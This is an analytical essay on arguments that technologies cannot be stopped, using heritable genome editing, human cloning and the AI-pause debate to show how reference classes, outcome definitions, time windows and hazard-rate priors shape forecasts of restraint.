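# Reference classes and time windows in arguments that technology cannot be stopped

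## What it means to say a technology cannot be stopped

Several countries built nuclear weapons and still stockpile them, despite decades of international efforts to prevent their spread. The United States built a large fleet of nuclear power plants and then, under heavy regulation, almost stopped building more. About thirty years after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries ban human cloning, and no one has credibly reported doing it. People who debate whether a society can refuse a technology cite all three cases and draw opposite lessons from them. The general question is what a forecaster can learn from past technologies about the chance that people will stop, or at least slow, a new one. The question has become practical because some people propose pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and a common reply is that nobody could.

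### Forms of the inevitability claim

The statement that a technology cannot be stopped can mean at least three things. The weakest version, the arrival claim, is that someone will build the technology eventually. The timing claim is stronger, holding that the technology will arrive at about the time the parts and knowledge it depends on exist. The futility claim is that resistance may change when the technology arrives or who builds it first, but won't change anything that matters. All three are inevitability claims because they describe a technology as coming whatever people decide.

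If a ban holds for eighty years and then collapses, the claim that the technology would eventually arrive is still true, but the claim about when it would arrive is false. Whether the ban was futile depends on what people did with the eighty years and on how much weight one gives to those who lived and died in that time.

Writers often call all of this "technological determinism", a label that covers two theories, which MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) distinguish in *Introductory essay*. The first is a theory of society, which holds that technology causes social change. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup, which White thought brought about feudalism by making it practical to fight on horseback with lance and sword. They answer that Anglo-Saxon England had the stirrup, but feudalism did not follow there. The second is a theory of technology, which holds that technical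 change follows science or its own logic and affects society from outside. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas wrote the best-known statement of this second theory in 1922, when they asked whether the steamboat was not inevitable, given the boat and the steam engine.

Inevitability claims belong to the theory of technology. A person can believe that nuclear weapons transformed world politics and also that governments could have declined to build them. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) define determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and by extension history, and report that science and technology studies has conclusively rejected it. Rejecting that idea leaves the steamboat question open, but MacKenzie and Wajcman do address it. They find a partial truth in determinism as a theory of society but reject it more firmly as a theory of technology,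 partly because it encourages people to ask how to adapt to technical change and to forget that they might shape it. They still accept that existing technology is an important precondition of new technology, which is a good part of what Ogburn and Thomas had in mind.

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the arrival claim most carefully in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He reasons that general progress can lead to a capability that nobody funds today, either by an indirect path or by improving instruments and understanding until the direct path takes very little effort. On this view, decisions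 about research funding affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

The conjecture concerns capabilities, so a society could abandon one machine for good and still reach the same capability with another. It does not imply that anyone will use a capability once it is obtained. It also applies only while development efforts continue, so a world that gave up research altogether would not refute it. Bostrom names two ways in which it could be false. Some possible capability might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, although research in general continues. Permanent restraint on a single technology would require this second possibility.

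Bostrom does not make the timing claim. He accepts that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or not at all.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes that most discussion of chance and path dependence in technology covers fairly short stretches of history, whereas Bostrom's conjecture "boldly considers the total span". That long span makes the conjecture hard for a forecaster to use. Even a ban lasting five hundred years could not count against it, and it gives no probability for any particular decade.

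The conjecture also does not make resistance pointless, so one can consistently accept the arrival claim and reject the futility claim. Sandberg worries that some technologies still to be found could end civilisation, and he considers this a good reason to try to use coordinated action to stop the conjecture from coming true. Even if every capability does arrive, the order can change how much harm follows. He sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

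### The strong form and the case for restraint

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is the clearest recent statement of a stronger view. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". On this view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, whatever people now choose.

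They extend this to AI in four steps. First, inventions depend on earlier inventions, and people discover these dependencies rather than design them, so each invention tends to follow soon after its prerequisites. Second, people have little control over which technologies they develop. A society can do without a technology that has good substitutes, but attempts to prevent one will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Third, an AI system that replaces a worker entirely will outcompete one that assists the worker, because the assisting system is limited by the human hours available, so someone will build the replacement. Fourth, they hold that full automation would bring benefits, such as medical cures and great material abundance, that far outweigh its downsides. They conclude that people should hurry it along, and they end the essay with an invitation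 to apply for a job.

These steps do not all support the same claim. The opening thesis is that the order of technologies and, roughly, their timing are fixed. By the second step, Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and deny only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology entirely. The last step requires the timing to be open, since urging people to hasten a technology makes little sense if they cannot change when it arrives. A charitable reader can reconcile these claims by taking "roughly" to mean that choices shift the date by an amount that is small on the scale of civilisation. But that amount could be a few years or decades, which is what most proposals for a pause aim to gain. On this reading, the essay is mainly an argument that a pause would be undesirable, and a weaker argument that it would fail.

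In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago notices the same narrowing, from technologies that emerge almost spontaneously to technologies that emerge if they offer a decisive advantage. He also complains that nothing could refute the narrower claim, because a defender can say of any missing technology that not enough time has passed or that it cannot have been decisively useful. This complaint is only partly fair. Restricting the claim to technologies with a large and quick advantage makes it easier to test, provided that someone sorts technologies by advantage before checking which were built. The claim becomes untestable when people infer the advantage from whether a technology was built.

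The researcher Matthijs Maas had made the opposing case three years earlier in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). By restraint he means a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. A count of such cases should include only those where the actor could have pursued the technology and had some reason to want it. Otherwise the failure to build any useless or impossible device would count as restraint. Maas argues that states and firms have delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that many people at the time thought inevitable. He thinks observers overlook these cases because people remember new weapons and failures of arms control, while technologies that nobody built get little mention. His other criticism, which is close to Drago's complaint but applied to historians, is that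 when observers do come across a cancelled project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

Maas grants that motives are hard to establish, and that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology was unviable or too expensive. He also thinks that several conditions that helped restraint in the past are weaker or missing for AI, including strong control by a single institution and a long development path with nothing profitable along the way. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

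Maas's Verfassungsblog essay and the Mechanize essay disagree more about how to classify events than about what happened. If a technology arrived thirty years late because a government blocked it, Maas would consider it a candidate case of successful delay. In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down to a valley floor, so they would treat the same delay as an obstacle that the stream got around. More historical evidence will not settle this disagreement until both sides say what they are counting.

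### Base rates and the outside view

The vocabulary for counting cases comes from research on forecasting. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls starting a textbook for Israeli high schools in the 1970s with a team of teachers and students. After about a year of work, each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the book took another eight. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He had not previously connected this knowledge with his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

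The other teams are a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose outcomes help estimate the likely outcome of a new one. The 40 percent is a *base rate*, the share of cases in the class that had the outcome in question. A forecaster who relies on such a class takes the *outside view*, while one who relies on the details of their own plan takes the *inside view*. The base rate is only a starting point. The expert rated Kahneman's team a little below average, which called for a forecast slightly more pessimistic than the base rate. Kahneman warns that the forecast's accuracy in this one case was surely a fluke, and he recommends the outside view only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

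That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, as another of his examples shows. A forecaster asked to guess the height of a woman who lives in New York City should begin with the average for women there, then adjust upwards on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. But the forecaster could equally have begun with the average for mothers of basketball centres and then adjusted for New York, because nothing about the woman determines which description is the reference class and which is the adjustment.

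### The reference class problem

Suppose a commuter wants to know the chance that her train will be late on a snowy Monday. On her line, 10 percent of all trains, 25 percent of Monday trains and 60 percent of trains in snow run late. Her train belongs to all three classes. The class of trains on snowy Mondays fits best, but it includes only two past trains, one of them late, so its 50 percent base rate is very weak evidence.

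The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any individual thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from class to class. In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed it as the problem of the reference class and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule is sensible and helps the commuter somewhat, since it gives her a reason not to use the figure for all trains. But she can't use it to choose between the figure for Mondays and the figure for snowy days, because neither class contains the other, and she still has to judge how many cases make a statistic reliable.

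Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem arise for the other main accounts of probability as well as for the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who defines probability by counting equally possible cases must decide how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who defines it as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result must say which features of the set-up have to stay the same on a repeat. Someone who defines it as how far evidence supports a conclusion must decide which evidence to include. Those who treat probability as a person's degree of belief can avoid the problem only by placing almost no constraint on what the person believes, and then the number gives no guidance. If they require beliefs to follow the known frequencies, they must again decide which frequencies to use. *Reference Class Problem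 and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that, in judgements on individual cases, calling the probability a degree of belief solves nothing until one knows which objective considerations should constrain it.

Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. There is a definite chance of delay given snow and another given Monday, but no unconditional chance of delay. He concedes that this does not solve the practical problem, because the commuter still has to decide which figure to act on.

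*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single prediction. Such tools can help an insurer with a million policies, but a forecaster who asks whether governments could pause AI has only one case and a short, disputed list of precedents. That forecaster can still state the reference class openly, give the base rate conditional on it, and show how much the answer changes under other reasonable choices of class.

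Those choices have a natural order, because each one limits the next. The forecaster first defines the outcome, since "stopped" could mean never built, built late, or built and never used. The forecaster then sets the time window in which to check for that outcome, because a ban that has held for thirty years may look like only a delay after a hundred. The third choice is granularity, or how finely to describe the technology, from a broad function such as energy down to a single reactor design. The forecaster can collect cases only after making these three choices, and can then check whether the sources record abandoned projects as faithfully as successful ones. The last choice is comparability, or which cases resemble the new technology closely enough for their outcomes to bear on the forecast, for instance in the advantage it offers or the number of actors able to build it.

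## Stating the outcome to be forecast

A forecaster can't put a probability on "it cannot be stopped" without first turning the phrase into a yes-or-no question that specifies four things. The *stage* is how far the technology must get: research, a first working example, deployment (someone offers it for real use) or wide use. The *actors* are those whose conduct counts, such as anyone, a named group of states or every leading developer. The *threshold* is how much activity is needed for a yes, and what evidence would establish it. The *date* is when the forecaster checks the outcome.

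Heritable human genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that a child born from it can pass the change on to descendants. It is a useful case to practise on because people have made confident and opposite statements about it. In 2020 three critics of the practice published *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky, 2020). Six years later the headline of the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026) called gene-edited babies "certain to happen". Neither headline gives a date or specifies what would count. The critics could still maintain that the world could have chosen otherwise if clinics started editing embryos in 2040, and believers in certainty could go on waiting if no clinic ever did.

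### What the 2018 births settled

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* that he aimed to make them resistant to HIV. He was sentenced to three years in prison. In 2017, "nobody will ever do this" and "people will hardly ever do this" would have sounded like much the same forecast. The births refuted the first but not the second. *Build-A-Baby*, from Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, describes only one publicly known case of edited embryos leading to births.

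Embryo editing has gone further in research than in births. In 2026 two teams edited human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that swaps one letter of DNA for another. A British group used it to study what the gene NANOG does in the first week of development, according to The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies*. The other team, at Columbia University, wrote that their work might be a step towards heritable editing but that clinical use remained premature, as Scientific American reported in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Britain is one of 70 countries with laws against heritable editing, by The Guardian's count (2026). The claim that Britain has stopped embryo editing is therefore true only if it refers to births, since research there continues.

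A forecaster also has to specify whose actions count. The Guardian's editorial stated that no country allows heritable editing. But a reporter told the public broadcaster KQED that the start-up Preventive was exploring other places for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. The two statements may differ only because a country with no law on a subject has neither approved nor banned it. With 70 laws in place, well over a hundred countries have none. Either way, anyone forecasting whether "the United States" will hold back has to specify whether an American company working in the Emirates counts.

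"Banned" is a poor outcome to forecast, because a ban can end long before the banned thing happens. In its spending law for fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear trials of new treatments, from acknowledging any application for research that involves intentional heritable changes to a human embryo. The law treats such an application as never received, so the trial can't go ahead. But the bar is attached to one year's funding, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The House passed a fiscal 2027 bill with the same condition in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). No fiscal 2027 spending bill had cleared Congress by 1 September. That day, the House approved a stopgap that the Senate had passed in August and that runs to 11 December (Marcia Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).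 The president signed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). Stopgaps normally carry the old conditions forward, so the bar should last at least until then. If it then lapsed, a company would still need the FDA's permission for a trial, and a birth would be further off still. A forecaster who cares about births should therefore forecast births and treat the law as evidence.

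A forecaster asked about "designer babies" would need to know whether a child edited to avoid a single-gene disease counts as one, because some companies pursuing embryo editing present it as a way to prevent disease. In 2025 three start-ups hoped to edit embryos intended for pregnancy. Preventive raised $30 million to study how to do this safely and prevent disease, the largest known investment in the field according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Bootstrap Bio ceased operations late that year, and Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). A news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the two closures to money problems and internal conflict, so they are weak evidence of restraint. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since founded Origin Genomics,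 whose stated policy is to work only on diseases. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose editing for enhancement, she answered that the technology was not ready for it.

With all four parts in place, a question might read: "Will public records show at least 100 births from edited embryos, anywhere in the world, by 31 December 2035?" If the threshold were one birth, the answer would have been yes since 2018. If the births had to come from a trial that the FDA has cleared, the probability could not rise, because every such birth already counts toward the original question. The question is limited to public records because secret births may have happened already, and we might never be able to answer a question that included them.

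### Claims that no amount of waiting can settle

An inevitability claim without a date can be confirmed by one example but never refuted, because an example could always appear later. Drago makes this objection to the Mechanize essay, which lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations developed independently. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. He anticipates the reply that his time window is too short, since Mexico City has cars today. He objects that, with a window that long, the claim becomes a prediction that all technology will eventually spread, which is different from invention. Cars reached Mexico from elsewhere, so they are not evidence that the Aztecs would have invented the cart themselves.

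A determinist's best reply is to name the conditions and a period in advance. In the Mechanize essay, which came out before Drago's criticism, Barnett and colleagues already limit their claim to technologies with a large, quick advantage and no good substitute. They don't specify a period, though some of their examples suggest a short one. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s, and by their estimate OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough computing power existed. A determinist could make the claim testable by saying that if a feasible technology would give its adopters a large advantage within ten years and has no close substitute, attempts to prevent it will fail within thirty years. A technology that met those conditions and stayed unbuilt for longer than that would refute the claim.

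Stating a time period affects whether human cloning counts as a counterexample. Barnett and colleagues discount it because it would take many decades, if not centuries, to deliver a competitive advantage, and because only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. If the claim covers only technologies that deliver an advantage quickly, cloning counts neither for nor against it. If the claim also covers slow technologies and sets a period of thirty years, that period ends about now, and cloning becomes a counterexample.

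Heritable editing is harder to classify. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts lists genetic manipulation of humans among the valuable technologies that people have slowed. Grace argues that it would make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement. By the reasoning that Barnett and colleagues apply to cloning, heritable editing would fall outside the claim, because a child edited today won't start work for about twenty years. Both classifications are defensible, but heritable editing is a counterexample under the first and irrelevant under the second, so a determinist has to choose between them before looking at the outcome.

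A single failure can refute the claim "We stopped it", but no period of success can confirm it, because the restraint may fail next year. We can truthfully say only that a restraint has held so far. That record helps a forecaster estimate the restraint's hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it fails.

An end date makes a forecast possible to check. In 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, so anyone can check in 2035 whether clinics held off. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose its use "for at least the next 10 years", citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical concerns. "At least" leaves the end open, but a forecaster can still make a first check after ten years. If clinics hold off for the decade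 and then begin, the moratorium will have done what its sponsors asked, but a determinist could cite the same events as proof that nobody could stop the technology.

### Delay as a separate outcome

Delay and prevention need separate questions because an answer to one doesn't settle the other. For example, a forecast might be about whether any clinic will start editing embryos by the end of 2035. If clinics start in 2034 but would have started in 2027 without restrictions, the technology has arrived by the deadline, but the restrictions delayed it by seven years. If no clinic has started by the deadline, but none would have started anyway because the method was unsafe, the technology hasn't arrived, but the restrictions didn't delay it.

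Grace suspects that people often confuse delaying a technology with stopping it forever. In discussions of AI risk, she thinks, people habitually treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, so that if nobody can stall AI forever, the stall counts as "essentially zero time". She had heard someone respond to the idea of slowing AI down by asking whether the plan was never to build it and to die when the sun consumes the Earth. She answers that things in the real world often come down to finite quantities. She offers her diagnosis of the habit as a weak guess that may be unfair, but it fits a sentence in the Mechanize essay, where Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable".

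A finite delay can matter a great deal, and it can be harmful. According to Grace, from the 1970s to the 2000s the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, every ten years of delay led to about half a million deaths.

### Estimating when a technology would otherwise have arrived

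To measure a delay, a forecaster needs the date when the technology arrived and the date when it would have arrived without the obstacle, its *counterfactual arrival date*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual date, and the length of a ban is not a reliable estimate of the delay. The strep A ban lasted about thirty years, but it could have delayed a vaccine by less than that, if the early candidates would have failed in trials, or by more, if researchers left the field and took their knowledge with them.

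One method is to find when the prerequisites were in place and add a typical lag. The two-year figure for GPT-4 could supply such a lag. Barnett and colleagues treat computing power as the prerequisite and use the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA to infer when it was in place. But lags vary widely even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and Grace writes that nobody made a serious, high-effort attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A historian who expected a two-year lag would find nine unexplained years and might wrongly attribute them to obstruction.

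Choices can also move the date of the prerequisites. Drago thinks that AI has come early, and that choices by companies and donors have brought general intelligence decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although this was not the most profitable option. Donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted that it would succeed. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, treat GPT-4 as having arrived roughly on schedule. They and Drago disagree partly about what to hold fixed. If enthusiasm for AI helped to pay for the chips that existed by 2020, a less enthusiastic world would have had them later, and the short lag that followed is weak evidence that the date was beyond anyone's control. But Drago's "decades" is not well supported either. He cites a tenfold shrinking of experts' timelines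 for general intelligence since 2020, which could simply mean that the earlier forecasts were wrong.

Laws and stigma may not yet have delayed heritable editing at all, depending on when clinics would have started without them. One forecaster might suppose 2022. Another might guess 2035, because the Columbia researchers still considered clinical use premature in 2026. By 2026, laws and stigma had caused four years of delay on the first assumption and none on the second, since safety problems alone would have kept clinics from starting. If the first clinic opens in 2040, the total delay is eighteen years on the first assumption and five on the second. A forecaster should give both figures, and should write down the counterfactual dates before knowing when the clinic opens, since afterwards it is easy to pick a date that favors one side.

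The dates and numbers in the better wordings below are illustrative.

| Poor wording | Fault | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies are certain to happen. | True since 2018 if one birth is enough; no date for anything more | Will public records show at least 100 births worldwide from edited embryos by 31 December 2035? |
| The world has stopped heritable editing. | No end date; no stage, though laboratory research continues | Will the years 2027 to 2035 pass without any clinic publicly offering embryo editing for pregnancy? |
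| The United States bans it. | Unclear about American companies abroad; the FDA rule needs yearly renewal | Will the FDA allow a trial involving pregnancy with an edited embryo to begin by 31 December 2030? |
| Nobody can stop a decisive technology. | No date; people can decide afterwards what was decisive | Of the feasible but unbuilt technologies that a panel rates in 2027 as offering a large advantage within ten years, will someone have built at least nine in ten by the end of 2057? |
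| A moratorium would only delay it. | No length of delay and no counterfactual date | Will the first clinic open at least five years after the date that a panel, writing in 2027, estimates for a world without restrictions? |

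## Choosing the time window

The date on which a forecaster checks an outcome can determine the answer almost by itself. Suppose a restraint has a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a year. Its chance of surviving for T years is exp(−hT), where h is the hazard rate. That gives 82 percent over 10 years, 55 percent over 30, 14 percent over 100 and about 1 in 22,000 over 500.

Two people could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about whether anyone can stop the technology. The restraint has an even chance of lasting about 35 years, so someone thinking about the next decade would be right to say that it will probably hold, and someone thinking in centuries would be right to say that it is bound to fail.

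The length of the past record matters too. Nobody knows that the hazard rate is 2 percent, so a forecaster has to estimate it from how long restraints have lasted so far, and a short record is a weak basis for a long forecast. Human cloning is a good example of the problem because both sides cite it and the restraint has not yet ended.

### Human cloning since Dolly

In 1996, after more than 250 attempts, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. The news came out in February 1997. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) recounts how governments around the world then rushed to ban human cloning or to say that they already had. President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research.

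Many commentators thought that the first human clone was only a few years away, according to Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*. Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of technology predictions, reviewed Wired magazine's issues from 1997 to 2002 and found that it routinely presented human cloning as the future. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human, wrote there in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within 12 months and quoted the president of a cloning company, who said he had no doubt that someone was already doing it. One magazine is a poor sample of informed opinion, but the fertility researcher Panayiotis Zavos made the same prediction to the U.S. Congress. Even the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, which wanted Congress to ban cloning, accepted that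 someone, somewhere might be certain to do it, and argued only that a ban could keep cloning from becoming routine.

Several people said they were trying to clone a human. Zavos and another doctor, Severino Antinori, promised a clone within two years and later reported pregnancies, but never a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed aliens had told them to clone people, set up Clonaid. It ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped it, then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It allowed no independent tests, and few people believed it.

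Conventional researchers who wanted cloned embryos for stem cells rather than babies found the work much harder than predictions had implied. Cloned human and monkey cells divided a few times and then stopped. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported success with human embryos, but by the end of 2005 his work had proved fraudulent. A team in Oregon under Shoukhrat Mitalipov used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it cloned human embryos in 2013. In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys, with two live births from about 80 embryos.

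Technical difficulty therefore explains much of the delay up to 2013, but less of the delay since then. Greely, writing in 2020, was less surprised that there was no cloned baby than that nobody was even announcing plans for one. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because demand is very low. Greely doubts that demand has disappeared, since there are still grieving parents, scientists who want fame, and billionaires who hope to live forever. Demand is hard to measure because people who would pay for a clone have no clinic to ask.

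By Greely's account, people announced cloning projects around 2000 but had stopped doing so by 2020. The law alone can't explain this, because he says the laws had barely changed in those two decades and many countries had never banned cloning. He also mentions that researchers learned to make stem cells from ordinary skin cells, which removed much of the medical reason to clone embryos, and that gene editing drew attention away from cloning. Karpf adds that cloning a person would take a whole team, with equipment and money, and that in a university every member would have to deceive the ethics board and risk their career. His argument fits a country with strict universities better than it fits a private clinic in a country with no law against cloning.

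As of 2026, there is no credible report of a human clone. *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* (Dushyanthen, 2026) explains that cloning mammals remains inefficient and costly. Companies nevertheless clone pets and livestock commercially, and a champion polo team has played on cloned ponies. The Swiss public broadcaster SRF drew the same contrast in *Klonen ist 30 Jahre nach Dolly alltäglich* ("Cloning is commonplace 30 years after Dolly"), reporting that no human clone had appeared but cloning had become an ordinary business.

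### Is one generation too short?

Barnett and colleagues object that one generation of restraint is too short to tell us much. A forecaster can test this objection with arithmetic.

If the restraint on cloning had a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of lasting 30 years, so its survival is good evidence against a rate that high. The chance of lasting 30 years is 55 percent at a rate of 2 percent a year and 97 percent at 0.1 percent, so its survival does little to distinguish between these two lower rates. But the chance of lasting a century is only 14 percent at a rate of 2 percent a year, compared with 90 percent at 0.1 percent.

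So Barnett and colleagues are right about centuries, but the record is quite informative about the next ten years, and they are wrong if they mean that it has no bearing on them. They could have made their point more strongly, because nobody had cloned a human embryo before 2013. Restraint has lasted about 13 years if we count from when someone could plausibly have attempted the birth of a cloned human, or less than nine if we count from the cloning of monkeys. A defender of restraint could answer that the funding bans slowed the research and so deserve some credit for the earlier years. Forecasters should state which start date they chose, because the choice is a judgement.

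Statisticians call a case like cloning censored, because the restraint is still in place when the record ends. Counting it as a permanent success is a mistake, and so is leaving it out because the outcome is not known yet, since that biases the estimate towards failure.

The American encryption controls that Barnett and colleagues cite, which collapsed within five years, show how large that bias can be. Their collapse, though quick, is evidence that restraint can fail. But a forecaster who counts quick failures and leaves out restraints that are still young will find that nearly all restraints fail. The correct method is to divide the number of failures by the total number of years the restraints were in force. Suppose, for illustration, that encryption and cloning restraints had the same hazard rate. One failure in 35 years (5 for encryption and 30 for cloning) gives a rate of about 3 percent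 a year, and a 75 percent chance that a similar restraint lasts a decade. Without the cloning case, the rate is 20 percent a year and the chance falls to 14 percent.

The same error affects a chart in *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post by the writer Kevin Kelly on the blog The Technium. Kelly looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the last 1,000 years and found about 40. He plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and concluded that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. But he plotted only bans that had ended. Recent bans could appear on the chart only if they were short, because longer ones were still in force.

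This would make bans appear to get shorter even if nothing had changed. If every ban in history had a 2 percent chance of ending each year, those that began 500 years before Kelly drew the chart would have lasted 50 years on average, while those that began 20 years before and had already ended would have lasted about 9. The chart is therefore not good evidence that bans have become shorter, though they may have.

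### From a quiet record to a forecast

With no failures on record, the simplest estimate of the hazard rate is zero, which is far too confident. A better method starts with a range of possible rates and reweights them based on the record. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the mathematics in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), named after the tendency of some things to have more time left the longer they have already lasted.

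The forecaster first chooses a *prior*, which describes how likely each hazard rate seemed before any evidence came in. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely. The forecaster then weights each rate h by exp(−30h), the chance that a restraint with that rate would have lasted the 30 years that this one did. High rates lose most of their weight. Finally, the forecaster averages the chance of surviving T more years over all the reweighted rates:

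∫ exp(−h(30 + T)) dh ÷ ∫ exp(−30h) dh = 30/(30 + T)

This gives the restraint on cloning a 75 percent chance of lasting another 10 years, a 23 percent chance of lasting another 100 and a 3 percent chance of lasting another 1,000. It has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

The flat prior treats a hazard rate between 0 and 1 percent as no more likely than one between 50 and 51 percent, which seems too pessimistic for a ban with wide support. Another reasonable and standard choice is a prior proportional to h^(−1/2), which gives more weight to low rates. Both belong to the family that Dorsch calls the gamma-exponential model in *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper. Under the second prior, the chance of survival is the square root of the earlier figure, which gives 87 percent for 10 years, 48 percent for 100 and 17 percent for 1,000. The two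 estimates differ by a factor of less than 1.2 over 10 years and almost 6 over 1,000.

Over long windows, the answer can depend almost entirely on the prior. Both of these priors imply that the restraint will eventually fail, because neither gives any weight to a hazard rate of exactly zero. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent belief that the restraint is permanent and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over rates from 0 to 100 percent a year. After 30 quiet years, the forecaster should be 77 percent sure that it is permanent. Compared with using the flat prior alone, including that initial 10 percent raises the chance that the restraint lasts another 1,000 years from 3 percent to 78 percent, but the chance that it lasts another ten only from 75 percent to 94 percent. Thirty years of evidence cannot justify that much confidence about the next 1,000. Most of the rise from 10 to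 77 percent occurs because the flat part of the prior put most of its weight on high hazard rates, which the record then ruled out.

The assumed lower limit on the hazard rate matters just as much. Ord points out that long survival stays plausible only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who thinks that no restraint can have a rate below 1 percent, and otherwise keeps the flat prior, should give the restraint on cloning a 68 percent chance of lasting 10 more years, an 8 percent chance of lasting 100 and practically no chance of lasting 1,000. People who disagree about whether humanity can refuse a technology forever may be disagreeing about this lower limit, and they can't settle that with a record of ordinary length.

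### When the hazard rate changes

So far we have assumed that the hazard rate is unknown but constant. It may instead fall as a restraint gets older, because people build habits and careers around a ban and breaking it comes to seem stranger. The norms around human reproduction still appear to be hardening in some places. In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law meant to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

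The average hazard rate in a group of bans can also fall without any of them getting stronger, because the weak ones fail first. Imagine 50 weak bans with a hazard rate of 10 percent a year and 50 strong ones with a rate of 1 percent. The average rate starts at 5.5 percent. After 30 years, about 37 of the strong bans survive but only two or three of the weak ones, and the average rate among the survivors is 1.6 percent. Ord describes the same effect for a single restraint, where the longer it lasts, the more evidence there is that it was robust all along. A forecaster who uses the flat prior should put the chance that the cloning restraint fails in the next year at about 3 percent. If it holds until 2056, that figure should drop by half, although the restraint may be no stronger.

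A hazard rate can also rise as costs drop and more people become able to do what the ban forbids. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculates how long a civilisation lasts once many people could destroy it with biotechnology. The same arithmetic applies to a cloning ban, or any other restraint that a single defector can end. If E actors can break the restraint and each has a small, independent chance P of doing so in a year, the hazard rate is about E × P and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Twenty clinics with a 0.1 percent chance each would produce the 2 percent rate and the median of 35 years.

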